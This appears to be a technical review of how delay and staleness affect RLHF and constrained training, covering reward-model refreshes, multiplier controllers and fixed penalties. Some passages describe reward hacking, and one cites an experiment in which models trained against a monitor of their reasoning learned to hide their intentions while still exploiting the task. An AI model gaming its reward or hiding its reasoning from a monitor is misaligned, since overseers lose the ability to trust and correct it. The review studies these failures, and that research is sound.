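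To test whether refreshing the reward model was worthwhile, Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies on a frozen one. For summarisation, both kinds of run used 60,000 labels and differed only in the source of the judged answers. Labellers preferred the refreshed version's summaries of news articles 65% of the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, the figure is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table. The table is the safer source because it includes the method, a majority vote of three people on each of 1,024 posts. The paper also gives 71% as the share of sentences that the refreshed version copied whole from the posts, so the figure in the introduction may be a mistake. The refreshed version had no clear advantage on the two style tasks, where it won 50% and 52% of comparisons.

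Even the 64% should be treated with some caution, because results varied considerably between training runs and repeating runs with human labellers was expensive. In the same table, a model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time on the Reddit posts, which suggests a lot of noise.

The researchers preferred large batches for later work because of software problems as well as the difficulty of checking labels. Labelling, reward model training and policy training all ran at once, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run, and it was hard to work on one part alone.

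Bai and colleagues also refreshed their reward model regularly when they trained a helpful and harmless assistant in 2022. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this as the first use of the iterated approach, intended to fix a reward model that was unreliable among high-scoring answers, where it had little data. Bai and colleagues restarted the policy from the same supervised model after every refresh, a choice that made a large difference in Wolf and colleagues' own experiments.

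### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for studying RLHF with simulated human judgements. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. They then trained a policy with 410 million parameters against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a weak, fixed KL penalty. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every method with eight random seeds.

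They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | the latest 1,000; all so far; a sample of all so far, kept at a constant size | using all of them worked best |
| Which reward model gives the score | the latest; the average or lowest score from all so far; one model with averaged weights | little difference with small reward models |
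| Where the policy starts | the original supervised model; the latest policy; a blend of the last starting point and the policy trained from it | the supervised model was the most reliable |

When they used all the comparisons and restarted from the supervised model, overoptimisation declined from round to round. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, and the policy achieved a higher gold reward for the same KL. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL for all three methods of choosing comparisons.

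The improvement slowed after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four. Refreshing the reward model let the policy move further before the proxy scores diverged from the gold scores, but in every round they still began to diverge again once the policy was far from the answers in the training data.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons helped most between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round that model had 4,000 comparisons to learn from, while the other two methods used 1,000. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. So the advantage probably came mostly from having more data and only a little from keeping old examples.

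Combining reward models helped more when the models were larger. At 160 million parameters, taking the average or lowest of their scores gave results close to those from using all the comparisons.

Whether a policy recovered depended on its starting point. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that used the same method of sampling comparisons but restarted from the supervised model improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to long training, which had made the policy's answers so alike that the new reward model had little to distinguish.

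Blending did better, and its average improved steadily, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. It also improved a lot with a larger reward model, possibly because the policy then degraded less in the early rounds.

These results contradict the assumption in Gao and colleagues' formula that a policy improves as fast after a late refresh as after an early one. If training continues from the damaged policy, a refresh that comes too late may not help at all. Restarting avoids this but throws away all the policy's progress. Wolf and colleagues kept the length of each round fixed, so their experiments don't show how late a refresh can come and still help.

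### Reweighting old labels

A refresh usually needs new labels, but Ackermann and colleagues found a way to retrain on the old ones. They give more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was. For each of the two answers, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the original one, then multiply the two ratios. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. This method corrects the reward model with the same kind of ratio that PPO uses to correct for old answers.

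In the main experiments, they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. At each refresh they also made the current policy the new reference policy for the KL penalty, because the retrained reward model should be accurate near that policy. A larger reward model again replaced people. The table shows how often this larger model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer from the dataset.

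| Task and model | Frozen reward model | One refresh | Two refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia (1 billion parameters) | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia (6.9 billion) | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia (1 billion) | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run. The gain on summaries also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, with 70.4% after two refreshes compared with 57.0%.

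Much of this gain came from moving the reference policy. In a test with one run per method, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, and moving the reference while keeping the first reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with one refresh and 71.7% with two, so moving the reference alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement seen with two refreshes.

The reweighting was also very mild. The researchers raised the raw weights to the power of 0.001 because they vary so widely that a few comparisons can dominate training. This turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. The results are therefore stronger evidence for moving the reference policy than for reweighting old labels.

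Ackermann and colleagues also tried refreshing after every 50,000 or 25,000 samples, and both did worse than 100,000, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues' formula predicts. The likely reason is that each refresh also reset the part of PPO that predicts how well an answer will score. Its predictions were poor until it had relearned, so refreshing more often meant that more of the training relied on poor predictions. We can't learn much from this comparison about how often to collect new labels, because these refreshes didn't add any.

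### Training the reward model alongside the policy

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) update the reward model without human labels. After each policy update, they collect answers to the same prompts from the old and new versions. They assume that training improves the policy, so they treat the new answer as better and retrain the reward model on these pairs, along with some older comparisons.

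The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first policy update and 54.1% after the second. A similar method with a frozen reward model reached 47.2% after three updates, although it had 50% more policy training data.

The reward model changed less evenly. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, its scores were:

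| Category | Original | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Difficult chat | 65.1 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 95.8 | 95.7 |

According to Shi and colleagues, the policy was already strong at reasoning, so its answers in that category made good training data. In the other categories, scores fell slightly after the first update and recovered most of the loss after the second. The average rose both times, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the temporary drop in safety.

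The method's weakness is that nobody outside the loop checks its assumption that the policy's new answers are better than its old ones. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, the new answers are worse, and retraining trains the reward model to score them higher. As safeguards, Shi and colleagues keep a policy update only if its answers beat the previous policy's at least 60% of the time, and they drop pairs in which the old answer scores much higher. But both safeguards rely on the existing reward model's scores, so they are unlikely to catch an exploit that already scores well. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimisation may occur if the updates continue without limit.

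Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, use human critiques to update their scoring model throughout training. The policy they train is a judge that compares two answers and writes a critique before choosing one. The scoring model then scores the critique. People have written critiques for some of the training data, so another language model can measure how well the policy's critiques agree with the human ones. At every training step, the code first updates the scoring model on these examples, then uses it to score critiques that have no human counterpart.

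The researchers compared this with a scoring model that they trained once and froze. The two were about equally accurate at first. As the policy changed, the frozen model gradually became less accurate, while the updated one stayed accurate and produced a better policy. This is unusually direct evidence of a scoring model going stale, because the researchers measured its accuracy during the run. However, they measured it against another model's reading of the human critiques, so the result depends on that model.

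Refreshing at every step was practical. Compared with training on the final choice alone, the whole method increased the time per step by 26% (from 156 to 196 seconds) for a policy with 7 billion parameters, and by 17% (from 655 to 766 seconds) for one with 32 billion. These increases include the time spent comparing critiques. The human critiques already existed, so training never had to wait for a person.

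### Can refreshing cause cycles?

A developer who retrains the reward model only on the latest answers may bring old faults back. Return to the prompt whose ideal answer is 200 words long. A straight line fitted to answers of around 100 words slopes upwards, and one fitted to answers of around 300 words slopes downwards just as steeply. Suppose that answers start at 100 words and initially grow by one word per update, and that the policy responds in proportion to the slope. If T is the refresh interval, then from one refresh to the next

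new error = (1 − T/100) · old error

where the error is the average length minus 200. This is the step-by-step loop with no delay and a gain of T/100, so it becomes unstable when the gain reaches 2.

| Refresh interval (updates) | Average length at the start and the next three refreshes (words) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100, 150, 175, 188 |
| 100 | 100, 200, 200, 200 |
| 150 | 100, 250, 175, 213 |
| 200 | 100, 300, 100, 300 |

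When the reward model is refreshed every 200 updates, each new model corrects the last one's mistake and introduces the opposite mistake. Every refresh looks justified because the latest answers are the wrong length. The swings grow at longer intervals.

Keeping the old data stops this cycle, but the reward model must also be flexible enough to use it. A straight line fitted to the scores of answers around 100 and 300 words long is flat, so the policy stays at its current length. A curve fitted to the same scores could peak at 200 words.

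This example shows only that cycling is possible. Wolf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of performative prediction, which covers models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. Repeated retraining settles if the training loss has enough curvature and no abrupt changes of slope, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. RLHF generally fails the last condition, because a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy. Without that condition, the theory neither guarantees that retraining settles quickly nor predicts a cycle.

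The experiments give only partial evidence that old faults return. When Shi and colleagues retrained the reward model on only the new comparisons, it got slightly worse, which is consistent with forgetting. But Wolf and colleagues saw substantial improvement over four rounds even when they used only the latest comparisons. They restarted the policy each round, which might have prevented a cycle, and four rounds are too few to reveal a slow one. The policies they didn't restart got stuck instead of cycling.

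Training the judge and the policy together might lead to a different failure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the two can converge on shared blind spots when they have no outside reference. As evidence, their survey cites the URPO method, in which rewards that the model generated for itself often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data. It also cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions in that reasoning and kept exploiting the task.

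The second experiment shows a policy adapting to its judge, but neither experiment shows the two converging on a shared mistake, so that part of the argument remains a conjecture. A shared mistake would also be harder to detect than a cycle, because it would produce high, steady scores, while a cycle's swings in answer length show up in the training logs.

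## Which remedies reduce the harm of delay?

The direct remedy for a stale reward model is to update it more often with fresh judgements. When readings arrive late, the developer can set a stricter staleness limit, which shortens the delay but leaves processors idle. If the delay has to stay, the developer can lower the controller's gain, use a better controller, correct late data when it arrives, or do without an adaptive penalty.

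### Lowering the gain

Skogestad's guideline for the simple loop, a gain that gives kτ = 0.5, translates into a short procedure:

1. Add all the lags together into one effective delay, counted in updates.
2. Change the penalty slightly and measure how far the error moves per update in response.
3. Divide 0.5 by the product of these two numbers to get the gain.

With readings four updates old, the effective delay is 4.5 updates, because each correction lasts for a whole update, which adds half an update of delay. If a correction of one unit moves the error by one unit, the rule gives a gain of 0.11. The loop would become unstable at a gain of 0.35.

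A Lagrange multiplier needs a different rule because the policy responds to λ gradually. In the earlier model, the policy approaches its new cost at a rate a and the loop's gain is α. Keeping α below a²/4 prevents overshoot when readings are prompt. Keeping it below a/(3τ), where τ is the expected delay, ensures the loop stays stable even if the actual delay is three times as long. The developer should use the smaller limit.

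Suppose the policy takes 50 updates to respond, so a is 0.02, and readings arrive eight updates late. The overshoot limit is then 0.0001 and the delay limit is 0.0008. The delay limit becomes the stricter one only when the delay exceeds about 67 updates, so a multiplier slow enough to avoid overshoot can easily tolerate ordinary delays.

The drawback is that correction comes late. When α is 0.0001 and the developer tightens the cost limit, the cost takes about 390 updates to move 90% of the way to the new limit. The runs by Hollinsworth and colleagues lasted only about 430 updates.

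Slowing the policy alone doesn't help much. Halving its learning rate halves both a and α, so the tolerable delay stays about the same and the overshoot gets larger. Halving the step size of λ as well doubles the tolerable delay, but the run takes twice as many updates. A lower learning rate still has a separate benefit, because the policy changes less while its training answers go stale.

Yu and colleagues prove a version of the trade-off between stability and violations. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation, calculates λ from scratch using each batch, and the proof still holds when λ is based on the previous policy. The proof uses two sensitivities: how far the best policy moves when λ changes, and how far λ moves when the policy changes. If their product is below 1, training converges, and the error is multiplied each round by roughly the square root of that product. Making λ less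 sensitive speeds up convergence, but halving its sensitivity can double the bound on the final violation. The proof covers policies stored as tables of probabilities, not neural networks.

### Predicting readings that have not arrived

A controller with late readings can't yet see the effect of its recent corrections, but it does know what those corrections were. In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller that uses this knowledge, now called the Smith predictor. Applied to a training penalty, it would work as follows:

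1. The code runs a simple model of how the policy responds to the penalty, and gives it every change in the penalty.
2. It notes the model's present value and the model's value one delay ago.
3. When a late reading arrives, it subtracts the model's value from one delay ago. The difference is whatever the model missed, such as a new source of drift.
4. It adds this difference to the model's present value to estimate the present error.
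5. The controller responds to the estimate as if it were a prompt reading.

In the simple loop, each correction shifts the error by its own size, so the estimated error is the latest reading plus the corrections made since. If the latest reading is 6 and the controller has since subtracted 2, the estimate is 4.

The following comparison uses that loop with readings four updates old. The policy starts at its cost limit, then learns a shortcut that raises its cost by 1 at each of the next ten updates. With no controller, the cost would end 10 above the limit. The table counts updates from the start of this drift, and the last column sums the excess over the whole run, ignoring any time below the limit.

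| Controller | Peak violation | Furthest below the limit | Stays within 1 of the limit from | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gain of 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.1 | update 85 | 121 |
| Reduced gain of 0.11 | 8.4 | 0.3 | update 21 | 94 |
| Gain of 0.3 with prediction | 6.9 | never below | update 18 | 73 |

The original controller has the lowest peak because it pushes hardest while the drift continues. But it keeps pushing after the cost has come down, and the cost then swings back to 4.2 above the limit at update 27. Reducing the gain removes most of the swing but raises the peak by about a third. With prediction, the cost settles soonest and the total excess is smallest.

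All three runs are identical for the first five updates because no reading has yet shown a violation, and the excess climbs to 5 in that time. A Smith predictor accounts for its own corrections, but it detects new drift no sooner than any other controller.

Its weakness is that the model may be wrong, but at a gain of 0.3 the loop stays stable even if the policy responds 2.6 times as strongly as modeled, or if the delay is 12 updates instead of 4. The reduced-gain controller, which needs no model, tolerates slightly larger errors of both kinds.

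The predictor becomes risky when the gain is raised. With a perfect model, it makes the loop behave as if it had no delay, so a gain of 1, which removes the whole estimated error in one update, appears safe. But at that gain, the swings grow if the model assumes a delay of four updates and the true delay is three or five. Each correction then shows up earlier or later than the model predicts. The controller treats the mismatch as new drift and makes a full-sized correction, which creates another mismatch.

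Both kinds of error are likely in training, because the policy's response and the delay can change during a run. The code could reduce the timing error by recording which version of the policy wrote each answer and counting only the corrections made since that version. Estimating the strength of the response is harder, because it would require small deliberate changes to the penalty throughout the run.

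### Adding damping to a multiplier

The PID Lagrangian method reduces oscillation by adding a proportional term to λ. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, study a version without the derivative term, which they call νPI (ν is the Greek letter nu):

average = ν · (old average) + (1 − ν) · error

λ = starting λ + K_P · average + K_I · (sum of all errors)

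The code also keeps λ from falling below zero. With ν at zero, the average is just the latest error. Suppose K_P is 1, K_I is 0.1 and a violation has just fallen from 10 to 6. The ordinary rule would raise λ by 0.6. νPI adds the same 0.6 but subtracts 4 because the violation fell by 4, so λ drops by 3.4 even though the policy is still over the limit.

The proportional term is a form of prediction that needs no model. For slow swings, it cancels about K_P/K_I updates of lag, or ten in the example. For fast swings, it mostly adds gain, so too large a K_P can reduce the delay margin.

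The same formula explains why momentum makes multipliers worse. Momentum is a common way to speed up training, in which each step includes a fraction m of the previous one. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the usual form of momentum is a special case of νPI with ν = m and

K_P = −K_I · m/(1 − m)

When the momentum coefficient m is 0.9, the proportional gain K_P is −9 times the integral gain K_I. Momentum then acts on the multiplier λ like nine extra updates of delay, and it raises λ more strongly when the violation is already shrinking. Negative momentum gives a positive K_P and some damping, but Nesterov momentum, a popular variant, never does.

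In one test, Sohrabi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate two kinds of iris with the widest possible gap between them. Each flower in the training data imposed a constraint with its own multiplier. νPI was the only method tested that reached the correct multipliers, while gradient ascent, momentum and Adam oscillated or failed to converge. νPI needed a K_P of at least about 1, and with larger values it worked over a wider range of K_I.

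A second test limited how much of each layer an image-recognition network could use. The ordinary rule overshot, leaving layers 5 to 28 percentage points below the 30% limit and wasting capacity. With νPI, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy on new images rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Raising K_P further eventually left the constraint unmet.

A third test required a classifier to give positive predictions to ten groups of people at equal rates. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified noise and made λ unstable, so this test needed heavy smoothing (ν = 0.99). Sohrabi and colleagues suggest fixing a large K_P and then trying several values of K_I. The three tests show that νPI damps a multiplier's own swings, but none of them added a delay, so they don't show how well it works with late readings.

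Another option is to raise the penalty's weight only while the constraint is violated. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds weight in proportion to the excess cost while λ catches up. It divides the extra weight by the square of the constraint's steepness, because the same weight changes the cost more where the constraint is steep. The method earned the highest reward within the cost limit on most of nine simulated robot tasks. The extra weight still depends on a measured violation, and the paper leaves delayed cost signals to future work.

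### Multipliers for every state

A single λ controls average cost, so a robot can still behave dangerously in one place if it behaves safely elsewhere. Some methods therefore train a neural network to output a separate λ for each state, such as each position of a car. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* explains that this makes lag worse because a change intended for one state spreads to similar ones. For example, an overdue increase near a hazard can also penalise safe places nearby. The network can also lose the penalties it learned for hazards that the policy no longer visits.

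The paper's first remedy is an extra penalty proportional to the square of the violation. If a state has a λ of 1, a violation of 0.5 and an extra penalty of strength 2, the effective weight rises immediately from 1 to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The ordinary rule would take several updates to reach that weight. The squared penalty also adds the curvature that damps oscillations in Platt and Barr's equation.

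In the second remedy, the code trains the network to output the new effective weight for each state, or zero if that weight would be negative. Earlier methods nudged the network's internal weights in the direction that should raise λ, but the resulting change in λ could be quite different from the intended one.

The paper proves that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions and reports better safety, higher reward and steadier training than earlier methods. The extra penalty takes effect before λ adjusts, but it is still late if the estimate of the violation is late.

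### Estimating what pushes the cost up

A PID controller reacts to the cost without estimating what made it change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* adds that estimate using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method that treats everything the controller doesn't model as a single unknown disturbance. In training, this disturbance includes the policy's learning, noise and errors in the model.

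A component called an observer estimates the disturbance from the difference between how the cost changed and how λ alone should have changed it. The setting ωₒ determines how fast the estimate adapts. The controller adds this estimate to λ to cancel the disturbance, along with terms for the present error and its rate of change.

The method also tightens the limit gradually. If the cost starts steady at 75 and the real limit is 25, the controller first aims for 75 and then lowers its target along the curve

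target = 25 + 50 · (1 + ct) · e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With c at 0.1, the target is 62 after 10 rounds, 45 after 20 and 27 after 50. A sudden demand for 25 would make λ jump and probably overshoot. The drawback is that the controller deliberately accepts some violation early in training.

The paper proves that the observer's estimation error is smaller than that of integral control at every frequency. The second part of the theorem is that the phase lag is also smaller if ωₒ is large enough. In the theorem, the paper calls this the lag of the estimation error, but the expression in the proof, arctan(ω/ωₒ), is the lag of the estimate itself. For a swing of frequency ω, that lag is about 6° when ωₒ is ten times ω.

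The model has no measurement delay, so this result concerns lag inside the controller. Written out in full, the rule is a PID controller that follows a moving target, and raising ωₒ raises all three of its gains. If readings arrive late, raising ωₒ to reduce the observer's lag could therefore use up the delay margin.

The experiments used three simulated robots (a car, a faster racing car and a four-legged "ant") on four tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The headline result is a cut of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match the best setting in a sensitivity test in which the racing car had to reach a goal, with PID as the baseline. The gains were smaller with default settings and five random seeds:

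| Racing car, trained with PPO | Episodes over the limit | Average violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, sensitivity test | 79% | 23.9 | 46.4 |
| ADRC, best setting in that test | 20% | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| PID, five seeds | 72% | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| ADRC, default settings, five seeds | 47% | 12.3 | 30.1 |

In the last row, the average cost during training was still above the limit. Results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points in both five-seed violation rates.

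The method's gradual tightening and its observer both seem to matter. In a test where the full method broke the limit in 33% of episodes, removing the tightening raised this to 65%, and removing the observer raised it to 54%. Greater safety sometimes came with lower reward. When a simulated hopping robot learned with TRPO, a relative of PPO, violations fell from 39% to 1% of episodes, but reward fell by about a quarter.

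Yu and colleagues also tested earlier intervention. Structural Dual Adaptation calculates λ from the average cost and the cost of the highest-reward trials. If those trials are also costly, λ can rise before the average cost reaches the limit. On the simulated ant, the share of updates over the limit fell from 38.7% with the ordinary rule to 6.7%, at almost the same reward. A version that always began to react at half the limit reduced it to 24.8%.

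λ changed about 12 times as much per update as it did under the ordinary rule. Fast, early reactions worked well here, but the readings were reasonably prompt.

### Correcting scores that arrive late

The methods so far change how a penalty reacts. Raj deals with a different loss, which occurs when a careful score arrives after the policy has already learned from a quick one and the training code throws the late score away. Retroactive Advantage Correction keeps the unfinished scores in a queue and uses them when they come in:

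1. A fast scorer marks the answer, and the policy learns from that mark immediately.
2. The answer joins a queue for a slower check, such as a code test or a larger judge model.
3. When the slow score arrives, the code subtracts the fast score from it.
4. It reduces the difference slightly for age, and multiplies it by the answer's importance ratio, which it caps at 1.
5. It adds the result to the next update's advantage, the number that tells the policy how much better or worse an answer was than expected.

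Suppose a fast scorer scores an answer 0.8, and ten updates later a code test returns 0.3, a difference of −0.5. In the meantime, the answer's probability has fallen from 20% to 15%, a ratio of 0.75. The default reduction for a ten-update delay is only 1%, so the correction is −0.5 × 0.75 × 0.99 = −0.37.

Raj proves that the corrections add up to the right total on average if the age weights suit the delays and the capped ratio averages 1 for each answer. The ratio averages exactly 1 only when the answers' probabilities haven't changed. If two equally likely answers shift to 60% and 40%, their capped ratios are 1 and 0.8, which average 0.9. If the correction was the same size for both answers, the method would lose about a tenth of it. The loss grows as the policy moves, so the guarantee is weakest under long delays, when it would be most useful.

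The main test used a toy problem with three states, two actions and a known right policy. With two slow scorers, the correction reduced the policy's bias by a factor of 47.9. With other numbers of scorers, the factor ranged from 13.7 to 39.8, and across five toy problems with two scorers, the median was 21.7. In a separate comparison with delays averaging 25 updates, waiting for every slow score reduced the bias by a factor of 27 but took 26 times as long. That comparison assumed the probabilities had not changed, so it did not test the capped ratio.

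Raj also checked the arithmetic on 500 prompts scored by language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but did not train a language model this way.

The correction fixes what the policy learns but doesn't change how a penalty controller reacts. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier, λ, already makes a similar correction, because it adds late cost readings to its running total when they arrive. The total is eventually right, but λ has the wrong value until then.

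### Doing without an adaptive penalty

A penalty with a fixed weight can't build up past errors. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

reward − λ · max(cost − d, 0)

with a constant λ. The penalty is "rectified", meaning that it is zero while the average cost is within the limit d. The drone shows why this can work. Flying more often adds 2.4 in reward for every 1.2 in cost, so any λ above 2 makes it worthwhile to fly up to the limit and no further. An ordinary fixed penalty has no such stopping point. It makes the drone fly always or never unless λ is exactly 2.

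Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of a reward. For rewards between 0 and 5 and an ε of 0.1, λ has to be at least 50. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the gap between the best and worst rewards doubles, and by the same argument λ has to be at least 100. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment.

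Removing the adaptive λ doesn't remove the feedback loop, because the penalty still switches on and off according to the measured average cost. Suppose the drone learns at its earlier rate, with λ fixed at 3, and the cost reading is ten updates late. The probability of flying rises past the ideal 50% to about 74% before the penalty takes effect, then falls to about 38% before the penalty switches off. This cycle neither dies out nor grows, whereas the ordinary multiplier's swings roughly tripled each cycle at the same delay.

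With the large weights in the theorem, late switching would change the drone's behaviour more abruptly. At a λ of 50, the first penalised update would cut the probability of flying from 74% to about 16%, and the second would cut it to zero. The drone would then hover until the delayed readings showed the cost was back within the limit.

Human raters compared the method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, they preferred the method's answers 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with one trained directly on labels of safe and harmful answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed. Like Safe RLHF, the method limits average cost, so individual answers can still be harmful. Developers also have to choose a fixed weight again if the scale of the reward changes.

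### Solving for the policy before changing λ

A multiplier also oscillates because it changes while the policy is still responding to its previous value. Dual methods avoid this by finding the best policy for one value of the multiplier, λ, before trying the next. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) describes a method that trains the language model on the combined objective for the current λ, adjusts λ according to the result, and repeats. The paper proves that this method can reach the best constrained policy, apart from a gap that depends on what the network can represent. It also reports experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human safety and preference judgements.

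The drawback is repeated training. If λ needs ten adjustments and each requires a full run, the developer must complete ten runs. Stopping each run early saves time but brings back some of the lag.

A KL penalty offers a shortcut, because the best policy for any λ then follows Lambert's formula, with exp((reward − λ · cost)/β) in place of exp(r/β). Suppose a risky answer earns 1 more in reward than a safe one and adds 1 to the cost. The reference policy gives each 50%, β is 0.5, and the limit on risky answers is 30%. The formula then requires

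(1 − λ)/0.5 = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85

so λ is 1.42. The developer can calculate this before training starts.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this idea in two stages. The first stage finds λ by minimising a function that depends only on λ and has no misleading local minimum. The second stage keeps λ fixed and trains the model without a constraint, so there is no controller to oscillate.

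*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) sets out what such guarantees require. The method learns from a fixed set of comparisons and assumes that the true rewards are a linear function of known features. It also needs exact averages over prompts and answers, which is feasible for a short list of candidate answers but a strong assumption for free-form text. The guarantee covers average performance on the given prompts and doesn't extend to different ones.

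*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* argues that a neural network may never reach the policy in the formula, which would make the calculated λ wrong for the policy that training produces. The paper's optimistic method keeps adjusting λ during training. A λ fixed in advance also can't respond if the cost model becomes inaccurate as the policy moves away from the reference. Fixing λ avoids oscillation, but the developer has to check the finished policy and perhaps start again.

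### Matching the remedy to the lag

The last column gives the setting in which researchers have tested each remedy. "Calculation only" describes a remedy's use for training penalties, but industrial controllers have used some of these methods for decades.

| Source of the lag | Remedy | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late readings, with an uncertain delay | Lower the gain in proportion to the delay | slower correction and a higher first peak | calculation only for penalties; image classifiers for learning rates |
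| Late readings, with a known delay and response | Smith predictor | fails at high gain if the model is wrong | calculation only |
| Infrequent measurement | Measure more often, or lower the gain | more computing time, or slower correction | calculation only |
| λ builds up and falls too slowly | PID or νPI | more sensitive to noise | simulated robots (PID); small classifiers and image networks (νPI) |
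| λ is too low when a violation starts | Extra weight during violations (*CSPO*) | one more setting to choose | simulated robots only |
| Changing pressure on the cost | ADRC-Lagrangian | accepts early violations, and sometimes earns less reward | simulated robots only |
| Separate multipliers for each state | Augmented multiplier network | an extra network and penalty to train | control tasks, not language models |
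| Scores that arrive after the update | Retroactive Advantage Correction | loses accuracy as the policy moves | toy problems, plus a check of the arithmetic on language model scores |
| λ carries over past errors | Fixed rectified penalty | needs a well-chosen weight, and can still switch late | language models, with a new cost model at the same time |
| The policy responds slowly to λ | Train the policy fully before each change in λ | repeated training runs | language models |
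| Answers from an old policy | Stricter staleness limit | idle processors | language models |
| An outdated reward model | More frequent refreshes | more labels and retraining | language models |
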